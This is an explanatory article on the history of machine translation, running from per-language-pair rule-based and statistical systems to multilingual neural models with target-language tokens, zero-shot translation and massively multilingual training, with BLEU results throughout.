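# From Single-Model Translation to General-Purpose AI: How Machine Learning Stopped Being Confined to One Task

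## Before 2015: a separate translator for each pair of languages

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Researchers began work on it in the late 1940s, and until the mid-2010s they usually built a separate program for each pair of languages, often for one direction only. A program that translated Russian into English could not translate English into Russian, summarize a letter or play chess. As of December 2026, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can translate, write software, prove theorems and answer questions about pictures.

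A task is a defined job with inputs and desired outputs, such as translating Portuguese into Spanish. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as translation, programming or robot control. The old translation programs were narrow even within their own domain, partly because each handled only one pair of languages and there are many possible pairs.

### Counting directions

A translation direction is an ordered pair of languages, source to target. Each of N languages can be translated into the N − 1 others, which gives N(N − 1) directions, so the number grows roughly with the square of N. Google Translate had reached 103 languages by November 2016, which makes 10,506 directions, and a 104th language would have added 206 more. Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) wrote in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that Google had until then needed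 to "build and maintain many different systems".

Data was a problem as well as effort. A system that learns from examples needs parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and most pairs of languages have little. Commercial developers favored languages with more customers. *EuroMatrix* (Koehn, 2007) reproduces a list of existing systems for the languages of the European Union, which has four entries for Czech and only one for Danish, paired with German.

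The usual way to avoid building a system for every language pair was pivot translation, for example translating Portuguese into English and then English into Spanish. For N languages, this required only the 2(N − 1) systems that translated into and out of the pivot language.

| Languages | Directions, N(N − 1) | One-way systems with a pivot, 2(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110 | 20 |
| 22 | 462 | 42 |
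| 103 | 10,506 | 204 |

Translating through a pivot language compounds errors. If each of the two steps gets 90% of sentences right and their mistakes are independent, the chain gets about 81% right. A pivot can also lose information even when the translation into it is correct. French and German both distinguish a familiar "you" from a polite one, but English does not, so when a French sentence is translated into German through English, the second system can only guess which form to use.

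In practice, the size of the loss depends on the data. The standard measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's output with a human translation of the same text. Papineni (2002) described it as a count of matching word sequences, where single words show whether the content is there and longer sequences show whether the text is fluent, with a penalty for output that is too short. In its usual form, the score is the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words. If the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat" and the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat", five of six single words match, as do three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word sequences. The geometric mean is 0.54, so a nearly perfect sentence scores 54. BLEU is therefore not a percentage of correct translations, and a good synonym gets no credit. Callison-Burch,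 Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two counterexamples. But BLEU is cheap to use, and most results from this period are reported in it.

In *462 Machine Translation Systems for Europe*, Koehn, Birch and Steinberger (2009) used translated European Union law to build a direct system for every direction among 22 languages. They compared each with a chain of two systems that translated through a pivot language. With French as the pivot, the chain scored at least two BLEU points lower in 348 of 420 directions, as expected. With English as the pivot, it scored at least two points higher in 281. The researchers thought that most of the texts were probably drafted in English, so that a Finnish and a Greek version are each closer to the English than to one another. They doubted that English has any linguistic advantage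 as a pivot. They had also used English to match up the test sentences across languages, which may have helped. The safest reading is that a pivot lowers quality unless the data already favour it.

### Hand-written rules and the interlingua

Long before anyone compared 462 systems, Warren Weaver proposed a more ambitious way to avoid building a separate translator for each pair of languages. Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, described it in *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a July 1949 memorandum that went to about 30 acquaintances. He admitted that he knew little about languages and suggested several approaches. In *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, Hutchins (1999) calls the memorandum probably the most influential publication of the field's early days.

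One of Weaver's proposals was to treat translation as code-breaking, as though a Russian article were an English one written in strange symbols. Another concerned ambiguity. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader can tell which only by seeing enough of the words around it. Weaver wanted someone to measure how many words are enough. He considered the problem fundamentally statistical, and thought that perfect translation was impossible but that a process with a known error rate was achievable. In the proposal he found most promising, he compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers who shout to one another and are barely heard. If they climb down, they find that the towers share an open basement where they can talk easily. He suggested that the way to translate Chinese into Arabic might similarly be to go from Chinese to a "real but as yet undiscovered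 universal language", and from there to Arabic.

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that does not depend on any one language. It appeals to developers of many-language systems because each language needs only two programs, one that analyses text into the interlingua and one that generates text from it, so n languages need 2n programs. Hutchins (1995), in *Machine Translation*, compares this design with two less ambitious ones. Direct translation goes from the words of the source to the words of the target with as little analysis as possible, and the whole program is specific to that one direction. A transfer system analyses the source sentence into an abstract structure, converts it into a matching structure for the target language, and generates the translation from that.

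In 1968, the French computer scientist Bernard Vauquois drew the three designs as a triangle, with the source text at one bottom corner, the target text at the other, and height representing depth of analysis. Direct translation runs along the base. Transfer goes partway up the source side, crosses to the target side, and comes down. The interlingua is at the apex, where both languages share a single representation and no transfer step is needed.

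All three designs used handwritten rules. The first public demonstration, by Georgetown University and IBM in January 1954, translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. According to Hutchins, the demonstration had little scientific value but brought in large-scale American funding. Real text was much harder to translate. By the mid-1960s Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, had concluded that the field faced a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait for machines that understood what they translated.

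An interlingua made that problem worse, because the analysis had to resolve every ambiguity that might matter in any target language. A transfer system can leave some ambiguities alone, such as a phrase that is vague in the same way in French and Italian. Vauquois's own group in Grenoble built a large interlingual Russian–French system between 1962 and 1971 and afterwards moved away from the approach. Hutchins (1990) reports that by the late 1970s the general view was that such systems had been too ambitious for the linguistics and computing of the day, and that transfer was more promising. The European Community also chose transfer for its Eurotra programme, as Arnold (1991) recounts in *EUROTRA*. The Community had nine official languages from 1986, and so 72 translation directions, and the programme aimed for a prototype that handled all of them in a single subject area. A few people kept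 pursuing an interlingua, including a Dutch project that spent the second half of the 1980s working on a modified Esperanto as the common language for twelve others.

### Learning from translated text

Researchers next dropped most of the rules. In 1993, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM described in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* how to learn translation from 1,778,620 pairs of French and English sentences from the Canadian Parliament. They credited Weaver with the idea and said that computers could now carry it out.

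To translate a French string f, their system looks for the English string e with the highest probability given f. By Bayes' theorem, that is the e for which

Pr(e) × Pr(f | e)

is largest. The factor Pr(e) comes from a language model, which gives high probability to well-formed English whatever the French may be. Pr(f | e) comes from a translation model, which gives high probability when e has the right words in roughly the right places to account for f. Separating the two lets each make up for the other. The translation model can be sloppy about grammar because the language model takes care of it.

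The program has to infer which word translates which. It begins by treating every pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely, so from "La porte est rouge" and "The door is red" it counts "porte" as a possible translation of "red". But other sentence pairs contain "red" and "rouge" without "porte". The program recomputes its probabilities from these counts, then its counts from the new probabilities. As it repeats this, "rouge" becomes a more likely translation of "red" and "porte" a less likely one. After enough rounds, the IBM system estimated the probability of "the" producing "le" at about 0.50, "la" at 0.21 and "les" at 0.16. Its only linguistic rules were those for finding where words and sentences end.

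Early systems stored translations of single words and treated each spelling as an unrelated word, so what they learned about "eat" did not help them translate "ate". Only 13 of the 39 forms of the French verb "manger" appeared in nearly 29 million words of parliamentary French. Later systems stored translations of whole phrases, which helped, but each consisted of many small components that engineers tuned separately.

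Brown and colleagues worked only on French and English, but they correctly expected their method to work for other pairs because little of it was specific to those two languages. Koehn (2005), in *Europarl*, trained systems for 110 directions on the proceedings of the European Parliament, and Koehn and colleagues produced their 462 with essentially the default settings of one software toolkit. Scores ranged from 72.1 for Maltese into English to 18.1 for Hungarian into Maltese, so the method did not work equally well for all languages.

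Only the method carried over from one language pair to another. Each of the 462 systems had its own training run and its own tables, so nothing the Spanish–Portuguese system had learned helped the Spanish–Italian one. Performance also depended on the subject matter of the training text. On news text, the German–English system, trained on law, scored 11.6, while one trained on parliamentary debates scored 15.7.

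### One trainable network

In 2014 two groups replaced the assembly of components with a single neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs other numbers. Training sets the parameters, which start at random values. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this for millions of examples.

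Text must be converted into numbers before a network can process it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. In 2014 these were mostly whole words; later systems generally use fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. A vector that stands for a word, a sentence or a picture inside a network is called a vector representation of it.

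Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two networks joined end to end. The encoder takes in the source sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Its state after the last word, 8,000 numbers in all, is the vector v that represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from v and produces the translation one word at a time, each word conditioned on v and on the words already produced:

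p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(y_T | v, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the source sentence and the y's are the words of the translation. The decoder ends the translation by choosing an end marker from its vocabulary, so the output may be longer or shorter than the input. To find a likely translation, the program extends several partial translations at once and drops the less probable ones at each step.

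The model had 384 million parameters and trained for about ten days on 12 million English–French sentence pairs. Its French vocabulary was limited to 80,000 words, and it put a marker in place of any other word. In one published sample, the marker replaces the surname of a member of Audi's board. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised the score considerably, from 25.9 to 30.6. The researchers had no complete explanation, but reversal puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, which probably makes the early stages of training easier.

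The main result was a BLEU score of 34.81 on the English–French test of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that compares systems on shared tasks. A standard phrase-based statistical system scored 33.30. This was the first time a purely neural translator had clearly beaten such a baseline on a large task, but it required combining the predictions of five networks. A single network scored 30.59, and the best statistical entry in that year's competition scored 37.0. In 2014, the neural method came close to the best statistical entry with a much simpler system, but did not overtake it.

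In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) tried to fix what they saw as the weak point, that the encoder has to pack every sentence, however long, into a vector of the same size. They gave a network of this kind, which they had trained themselves, a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The translation began well but then said the admission was based on the doctor's state of health.

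Their remedy was attention. The encoder keeps one vector h_j for each position j in the source sentence. Before producing the i-th word of the translation, the decoder scores every position for its relevance at that moment, using a small network that trains along with the rest. The scores e_ij then become weights that are positive and sum to one, and the weights give an average:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

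c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The decoder uses a new blend, c_i, for each word, whereas the earlier design used the same v throughout. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, it gave the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European", although no one had programmed it to reverse the order.

With the same data and the same limit on sentence length in training, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and longer training raised it to 28.45. The statistical system still scored higher, at 33.30. Much of the gap came from the network's vocabulary, which was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored slightly higher, 36.15 to 35.63, although the statistical system was also trained on 418 million words of single-language text. The gain is more certain than the claim that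 the fixed-size vector was such a bottleneck, because Sutskever and colleagues, who used a larger model and reversed the input, saw only a slight decline on their longest sentences. Attention remained in use, and the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, is built mainly from it and does away with the word-by-word chain of states.

A neural network trained to translate English into French still did nothing else, so each direction needed its own model. But neural translation removed the obstacle to sharing one model across languages. In a rule-based system, the grammar of French was a separate piece of work that could hardly be merged with the grammar of Finnish. A neural translator consists entirely of parameters, all trained in the same way. Sutskever and colleagues noted in passing that their design made it natural to train on several language pairs at once,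 and they expected the method to do well on other sequence tasks, including ones outside translation.

### Four senses of generality

"General" can mean at least four things in machine learning, and arguments about general AI often slide from one to another.

A *learning method* is general if developers can apply it to many tasks, training it afresh for each. Statistical translation was general in this way, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is an even clearer example. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game but no examples of human play. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these to look ahead and pick moves. The program plays against itself, and training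 shifts the estimate towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's choices. In hundred-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo at shogi by 90 wins to 8, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 to 40. The settings were the same for all three games, apart from one that scales with the number of legal moves.

But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The shogi network had no training on Go, and the layout of its inputs and outputs follows the rules of shogi. Plaat's textbook on these techniques, *Learning to Play* (2026), describes their history as a move from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". That fairly describes AlphaZero's training method, but each trained network could play only one game, like Stockfish.

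A *trained model* is general if one set of parameters does many tasks. The multilingual model that Google announced in 2016, which translates in several directions with a single network, is an early and modest example. A model that can both translate contracts and repair programs is a stronger one. A model can be general in this sense whether or not its tasks share anything inside it. A large enough network could in principle hold 462 translators that have no more in common than separate programs do.

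*Transfer* occurs when training on one task changes performance on another. If training on Spanish improves a model's Portuguese, the transfer is positive. The effect can also be negative, which is called interference, when tasks compete for the same parameters and training on one makes the model worse at the other. Google's model showed positive transfer when it translated between Korean and Japanese after training that paired each language only with English.

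Finally, a system can be general in that it *learns new tasks quickly*, from a few examples or a short explanation. Two common ways to do this are fine-tuning and in-context learning. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a small dataset, which changes its parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the instructions or examples in the prompt. For example, a user pastes in three product descriptions in the house style, and the model writes a fourth to match. AlphaZero shows that a system with a general method doesn't necessarily learn from so little data. It overtook Elmo at shogi in under two hours, but thousands of specialized chips were generating games for it, and by then it had trained on about 450 million board positions. A decent chess player can learn the rules of shogi in an evening and play a recognizable game the same week.

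## 2015 to 2017: one network learns many language pairs

In 2015 and 2016, researchers tested how much of a neural translator's encoder, decoder and attention mechanism could be shared across translation directions. They first shared only the encoder, and by the end of 2016 two groups had built networks that used the same layers for every language.

### Sharing part of the network

*Multi-Task Learning for Multiple Language Translation* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2015) described a model built at the Chinese company Baidu that translates English into Spanish, French, Dutch and Portuguese. The model uses one English encoder for all four directions, but each target language has its own decoder and attention mechanism. It trained on a thousand small batches from one language pair, then a thousand from the next, and every batch adjusted both the shared encoder and the decoder for that pair.

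Trained on about two million European Parliament sentence pairs per direction, the shared model outscored the separately trained model in each of the four directions, by 0.48 BLEU points (Portuguese) to 1.38 (Spanish). When the researchers cut the Dutch and Portuguese data to 300,000 pairs each, about 15% of the original, the shared model still led by 1.26 points in Dutch and 1.06 in Portuguese.

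The word vectors suggest why. In the separate English–Portuguese model trained on the reduced data, the English words with vectors closest to "crime" were "care", "remember" and "three". In the shared model, they were "terrorism", "criminal" and "homelessness". The Spanish and French data had given the encoder more practice with English, which improved translation into Portuguese, an effect called positive transfer.

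It was less obvious how to add more source languages. Attention matches words in one language to words in another, and languages order their words differently, so each pair seemed to need its own attention mechanism. N source and M target languages would then require N × M mechanisms, so the number would again grow quadratically.

Firat, Cho and Bengio (2016), in *Multi-Way, Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with a Shared Attention Mechanism*, used a single attention mechanism for all language pairs. Their model has an encoder for each source language and a decoder for each target language, plus small conversion layers that put every encoder's vectors into a common format. With N source languages and M target languages, it has roughly N × E + M × D + A parameters, where E, D and A are the sizes of one encoder, one decoder and the attention mechanism (Stap, 2025, *Analyzing and Improving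 Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*). Translating ten languages into one another takes ten encoders and ten decoders with this design, compared with ninety of each if every pair has its own model.

They trained it on the ten directions between English and French, Czech, German, Russian and Finnish. It had half as many parameters as ten separate models. On the test set it scored higher than the separate models in all five directions into English and lower in all five out of English. The largest gain was 1.00 BLEU point, from Russian to English, and the largest loss was 1.82 points, from English to French. A likely reason is that every training corpus had English on one side, so the English decoder learned from all five corpora, while the Finnish decoder, for example, learned from only one.

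Sharing helped most when data was scarce. For German into English, Firat and colleagues raised the score from 13.20 to 16.26 with 210,000 German–English sentence pairs, but only from 23.01 to 23.52 with 1.68 million. The extra English text seen by the shared model accounted for less than half of the gain with 210,000 pairs, since a separate German–English model given that text reached only 13.88.

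### Sharing everything

A single decoder that serves every target language needs a signal indicating which language to produce. In November 2016, two groups put that signal in the input text, so they could use an ordinary translation network without changing it.

In *Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder*, Ha, Niehues and Waibel (2016) added a symbol for the target language at both ends of the source sentence. They also labelled every word with its language. A name such as "Obama" therefore had separate vocabulary entries for German and English, and the network had to learn that the two were related.

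They tested the method on English-to-German translation with a small collection of translated TED talks. The ordinary model scored 24.35 on one test set. Adding French–German talks raised the score to 26.64, but adding German sentences paired with themselves instead raised it to 26.99. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training on more German text, whatever the source language.

The other group, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google, dropped the labels. Their system, described in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), used one vocabulary for all languages and added an artificial token at the start of the source sentence to specify the target language. The table compares the designs for N languages that all translate into one another.

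| Design | What stays separate | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model per direction | Everything | N(N − 1) × (E + D + A) |
| Dong and colleagues, extended to N source languages | Encoders, decoders, and attention for each direction | N(E + D) + N(N − 1) × A |
| Firat and colleagues | Encoders and decoders | N(E + D) + A |
| Ha and colleagues | Vocabulary entries | E + D + A, with a vocabulary that grows |
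| Johnson and colleagues | Nothing | E + D + A |

In the last design, developers can add a language without adding parameters. But each language then has a smaller share of the network, which can lower quality.

Dabre, Chu and Kunchukuttan wrote in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) that separate encoders and decoders gradually lost popularity after Google showed that such large models were unnecessary. According to Stap, full sharing became the foundation for models that cover more than a hundred languages. The target-language token also remained in use, and *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) still puts a tag for the target language before the source sentence.

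### How the target-language token works

Google's researchers started from the company's existing single-pair translator, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. The translator has eight encoder layers, eight decoder layers and an attention mechanism. The researchers changed only the data.

One change was to the vocabulary. The base system already split words into word pieces, fragments that a program selects from the training text. The program looks for the set of a given size that divides the text into the fewest pieces. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "makers" is one piece but "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A mark shows where each word begins, so software can rejoin the pieces. Because the pieces can spell almost any word, the model no longer needs the unknown-word marker that limited the systems of 2014.

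Google's multilingual model used a single list of about 32,000 word pieces, selected from the text of all its languages. Spanish and Portuguese share many words and stems, so they also share many pieces, and training on a piece in one language changes how the model handles it in the other. In 2020, Dabre and colleagues still found no conclusive proof that a shared vocabulary works better or worse than separate ones.

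Google also pooled the training data. Every sentence pair got the token for its target language and went into one mixed collection. If direction k has the token t_k, training looks for the parameters θ that maximize

L(θ) = Σ_k w_k × (average of log p(y | t_k, x; θ) over the sentence pairs of direction k)

where x is a source sentence, y is its translation, and w_k is the share of training examples that come from direction k. The same θ appears in every term, so an adjustment that helps one direction can help or harm the others.

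Developers can change the weights w_k by repeating data, which is called oversampling. In a pool of nine million French and one million German sentence pairs, German makes up a tenth of the examples. Including each German pair nine times raises that share to half.

The network learns the meaning of the token during training, without anyone programming it. The pool contains English sentences with Spanish translations and English sentences with Portuguese ones, and the English words alone do not indicate which language is wanted. A network that ignored the token would often assign high probability to the wrong language, and training reduces that error by making the output depend on the token.

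Google's researchers used a sentence from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as an example, "Here the other guinea-pig cheered, and was suppressed." To translate it into Spanish, software puts a to-Spanish token in front and splits the sentence into pieces. "Here" probably stays whole, while "suppressed" may become two or three pieces. The token and the pieces each have a vector, and the network processes them all in the same way.

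The encoder turns this sequence into a new sequence of vectors, one per piece. Its lowest layer processes the sentence in both directions, and the layers above process it from left to right. Since the token comes first, it can affect the vector of every later piece. The vector for "guinea" can therefore depend on whether the model is translating into Spanish or Portuguese.

The decoder then gives a probability to every piece in the vocabulary, including the Portuguese, Japanese and English ones if the model has those languages. Nothing blocks the wrong languages. They are merely improbable. "Aquí" gets a high probability and becomes the first word, and the decoder continues piece by piece to the end marker. Software then joins the pieces:

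"Aquí el otro conejillo de indias animó, y fue suprimido."

Now replace only the first token with the one for Portuguese. The English pieces and all the parameters stay the same, but the encoder's vectors change, and with them the decoder's probabilities. The output becomes:

"Aqui a outra cobaia animou, e foi suprimida."

The model used a feminine noun for the guinea pig, "cobaia", and made the words for "other" and "suppressed" agree with it, so it did more than swap word for word. However, both translations use a verb that normally means to encourage or liven up someone else, which isn't what the guinea pig did.

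### Blending languages

Because the token is only a vector, Johnson and colleagues could also mix two of them. They fed in

(1 − w) × v_Spanish + w × v_Portuguese

in place of a single token and raised w from 0 to 1. One might expect a language halfway between the two. For the guinea-pig sentence, the output was still the same Spanish at w = 0.30. At 0.40 it began with the Spanish "Aquí" and continued in Portuguese, and at 0.42 it was Portuguese throughout.

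In most of their tests, the output likewise switched from one language to the other near the middle. The researchers thought this happened because the decoder has learned which words follow which, and a Portuguese word rarely follows a Spanish one. As the sentence gets longer, the words already produced matter more than the token at the beginning.

Other pairs had odder transitions. Between Japanese and Korean, the model's output mixed both scripts at w = 0.58. At w = 0.60, the words were all Korean but in an unnatural order. Between Russian and Belarusian, the output passed through Ukrainian, although neither token represented Ukrainian.

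The Google model handled input that mixed languages better than it handled mixed tokens. Its design does not label the source language, so a user can switch languages halfway through a sentence. A model trained to translate Japanese and Korean into English translated a sentence that began in Japanese and ended in Korean as "I am a student of Tokyo University," even though its training data contained no such mixtures. When the whole sentence was in Japanese or in Korean, it wrote "at" instead of "of". The researchers added that failures were easy to find, and that the model sometimes just copied part of the input.

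A sentence usually makes its own language clear without a source-language token, although a word spelled the same way in two languages could in principle cause confusion. *MultiSlav* (2025), a project on translation among Slavic languages, compared models given only a target-language token with models given both tokens and found no difference in performance.

### What sharing did to quality

Google tested three arrangements. A many-to-one model translates several languages into English, a one-to-many model translates English into several, and a many-to-many model does both. Google grouped Japanese with Korean and Spanish with Portuguese, then added French and German to train a larger model on twelve directions. The table gives BLEU scores on Google's own data for the eight directions that appear in every comparison. "One-sided" means many-to-one for the first four rows and one-to-many for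 the rest.

| Direction | Separate model | One-sided | Many-to-many | Twelve directions, 255M parameters | Twelve directions, 650M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese → English | 23.41 | 23.87 | 22.86 | 21.62 | 23.18 |
| Korean → English | 25.42 | 25.47 | 24.76 | 22.87 | 24.67 |
| Spanish → English | 38.00 | 38.73 | 37.65 | 36.04 | 37.45 |
| Portuguese → English | 44.40 | 45.19 | 44.02 | 42.53 | 43.87 |
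| English → Japanese | 23.66 | 23.73 | 23.12 | 21.10 | 21.70 |
| English → Korean | 19.75 | 19.58 | 19.73 | 18.41 | 18.28 |
| English → Spanish | 34.50 | 35.40 | 34.69 | 34.25 | 34.70 |
| English → Portuguese | 38.40 | 38.63 | 37.25 | 37.35 | 37.92 |

The many-to-one models beat the separate models in every case, though sometimes by too little to matter. The one-to-many models beat them in three of four cases. The many-to-many models were slightly worse in seven of the eight directions, even though each had only four directions to learn. Each was the same size as a separate model, so four directions had to share the capacity previously used for one.

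On the smaller public WMT data, scores depended heavily on how the training data was mixed. Separate models scored 24.67 for English–German and 38.95 for English–French. In a many-to-many model without oversampling, German fell to 21.92 and French to 37.45. Oversampling the scarcer German data raised German to 24.49 but lowered French to 36.23, so it shifted the interference from German to French without eliminating it.

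The twelve-direction model was the main test of how many parameters and how much computing a shared network could save. Twelve separate models of 255 million parameters each have about 3 billion in total. A single model with 255 million parameters scored an average of 1.72 BLEU points (5.6%) lower than the separate models. One with 650 million, about a fifth of the combined size, scored 0.76 points (2.5%) lower. Training a single model took roughly a twelfth of the computing that the twelve separate models needed, so each direction also got far less training.

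The extra parameters helped translation into English more than translation out of it. Going from 255 to 650 million parameters cut the average loss into English from 1.8 points to 0.4, but out of English only from 1.6 to 1.1. English to Korean did not improve, and English to German was still 2.4 points below its separate model. Firat and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a different design. Translating into several languages with one decoder seems harder than translating from several with one encoder.

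In the 2016 results, one shared model nearly matched many separate models while using a fraction of the resources, and it translated better in some directions but not all. That was enough for Google to use it, and when Schuster and colleagues announced the system in November 2016, multilingual models were already serving 10 of the 16 language pairs Google had most recently launched.

### Translating between pairs without examples

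Full sharing also lets users request zero-shot translation, which is translation in a direction for which the model saw no parallel data. For example, a model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish has seen Portuguese sentences and the to-Spanish token, but never together. A user can still put the to-Spanish token in front of a Portuguese sentence.

There was good reason to expect that a model would fail to translate between a pair of languages it hadn't been trained on. *Zero-Resource Translation with Multi-Lingual Neural Machine Translation* (Firat, Sankaran and colleagues, 2016) had tested this on a model with separate encoders and decoders, which had learned to translate Spanish and French to and from English. Connecting its Spanish encoder to its French decoder scored below 1 BLEU, while translating through English scored 20.4.

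They concluded that each part worked but that the French decoder could not use vectors from an encoder it had never been paired with in training. To fix this, they took French–English sentence pairs, had the model translate the English side into Spanish, and trained a copy of the attention mechanism on the resulting Spanish–French pairs. Direct translation scored 10.14 with 10,000 such pairs and 17.61 with a million, still lower than translating through English. The model scored higher than that only when the decoder received the Spanish sentence and its English translation together.

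Johnson and colleagues needed no such repair. They tested Portuguese-to-Spanish translation with two models. One was trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and the other was trained on those two directions and their reverses.

| System | Portuguese–Spanish training data | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, two-direction model | None | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, four-direction model | None | 24.75 |
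| Older phrase-based system, through English | None | 28.99 |
| Two separate neural models, through English | None | 30.91 |
| Neural model trained directly on the pair | All available | 31.50 |
| Four-direction model after further training | About a tenth of that | 31.77 |

Zero-shot translation worked, in the sense that the model produced usable Spanish for a language pair it had not been trained on. But the better zero-shot model scored 6.16 points lower than pivoting, which chained two neural models through English. It even scored lower than the older phrase-based system that neural translation was replacing. The practical advantage of zero-shot translation was speed, because it took one translation step instead of two, which halved the time.

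The four-direction zero-shot model scored three points higher than the two-direction model with no more parameters, even though its additional training was in translating from Spanish and into Portuguese, the opposite of what the test required. The researchers suspected that it had learned a form of interlingua, and they plotted its internal vectors to look for one. There may also be a simpler reason for the higher score. In the two-direction model, Portuguese was always translated into English and English into Spanish, so the source language alone determined the target and the network had little need for the target-language token. In the four-direction model, English could be translated into either Spanish or Portuguese, and only the token determined which.

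The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. Adding a modest amount of real Portuguese–Spanish data raised the four-direction model's score by seven points, putting it slightly (0.27 points) above the model trained on ten times as much. This matters because translators have produced little parallel text for many pairs without English, and a model that has already learned both languages through English needs less of it.

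Portuguese and Spanish are also an easy case, since they are close relatives. For Spanish into Japanese, the twelve-direction model scored 9.14 zero-shot, about half the 18.00 achieved by going through English. Ha and colleagues, working with much less data, scored 10.77 for German into French with their better version, compared with 13.41 through English and 16.65 for a directly trained model. Around 18% of the words in their output were in the wrong language. They thought the target symbol was too weak a signal, and that once the first word was in the wrong language, the rest tended to be too. Later researchers found the same fault in much larger models.

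Zero-shot translation works only between languages the model has already learned separately, one as a source and the other as a target. A model that has never trained on Hungarian cannot translate from it, regardless of which token starts the input.

Google also tested how much direct data helps, using English, Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian. A model trained only on pairs with English scored 16.73 zero-shot for Ukrainian into Russian. A new model trained from scratch with Russian–Ukrainian and Russian–Belarusian data included scored 30.53. Continuing to train the original model on a small portion of that data, for 3% of its original training time, raised its score to 29.92. The same additional training raised Belarusian into Russian from 56.53 to 78.63, compared with 82.50 for the model trained from scratch. Scores that high are rare in translation and probably mean that the test sentences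 were unusually easy to match, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves. The additional training barely affected the six directions to and from English, whose scores changed by no more than 0.3 points.

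## 2018 to 2022: from a dozen languages to two hundred

Google's largest shared model of 2016 handled twelve directions. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Aharoni, Johnson and Firat, 2019) described a single model that translated 102 languages to and from English. The model was trained on at most a million examples per direction and scored higher than strong separate models. Google then removed the limit on data, and the results became less even.

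### What small languages gain and large ones lose

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, trained one model on more than 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, each in English and one of 102 other languages. The language with the most data had about two billion pairs, and the one with the least had about 35,000. Researchers call a language with little text or parallel data low-resource, and one with plenty high-resource.

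The shared model had about 400 million parameters, roughly as many as each of the separate models the researchers trained for comparison, so all 204 directions had to fit into the capacity of one separate model. The table gives average BLEU scores.

| Languages | Into English, separate models | Into English, shared model | Out of English, separate models | Out of English, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
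| 25 with the most data | 37.61 | 33.85 | 29.34 | 28.03 |
| 52 in the middle | 31.41 | 30.25 | 17.50 | 16.91 |
| 25 with the least data | 21.63 | 26.96 | 11.72 | 12.75 |

*Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation* (Bapna and Firat, 2019) reports an average gain of 5 BLEU points for the 30 or more languages with the least data. Judging by the table, that figure fits translation into English (5.3 points for the 25 languages with the least data) much better than translation out of English (1.0). For the languages with the most data, the shared model lost 3.8 points when translating into English and 1.3 when translating out of it.

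A language with 35,000 sentence pairs gives a network little to learn from, so it benefits from what the network learns from other languages. A language with two billion pairs gains little from the others and has to share the network's parameters with them. Translation into English gained more than translation out of it, as in Firat and colleagues' 2016 model. Arivazhagan and colleagues describe translation into English as one task with many kinds of input, and translation out of English as many separate tasks, which share less.

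They also trained a model of the same size only to translate into English. It scored 30.56 for the smallest 25 languages and 36.61 for the largest 25, where it was only a point below the separate models. So most of the loss on the largest languages came from having to translate out of English as well.

Interference grew with the number of languages. The researchers trained models on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and compared them on the ten languages all four shared. Quality fell for all ten as the number rose, most for those with more data. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Part of the drop in this experiment may have occurred because the models saw fewer training examples of the original ten languages as others were added.

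Adding parameters recovered much of the quality that the large languages had lost. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 48 layers averaged 29.46 out of English for the top 25 languages, slightly above the separate models. A model of the same size with 24 wider layers reached only 28.36. For the smallest 25 languages, the wider model scored 11.14, lower than the 400-million-parameter model, because it overfitted, learning the training sentences too closely to do well on new ones. Bapna and Firat reported that a 128-layer model with over six billion parameters gained another 5 points on average across all languages.

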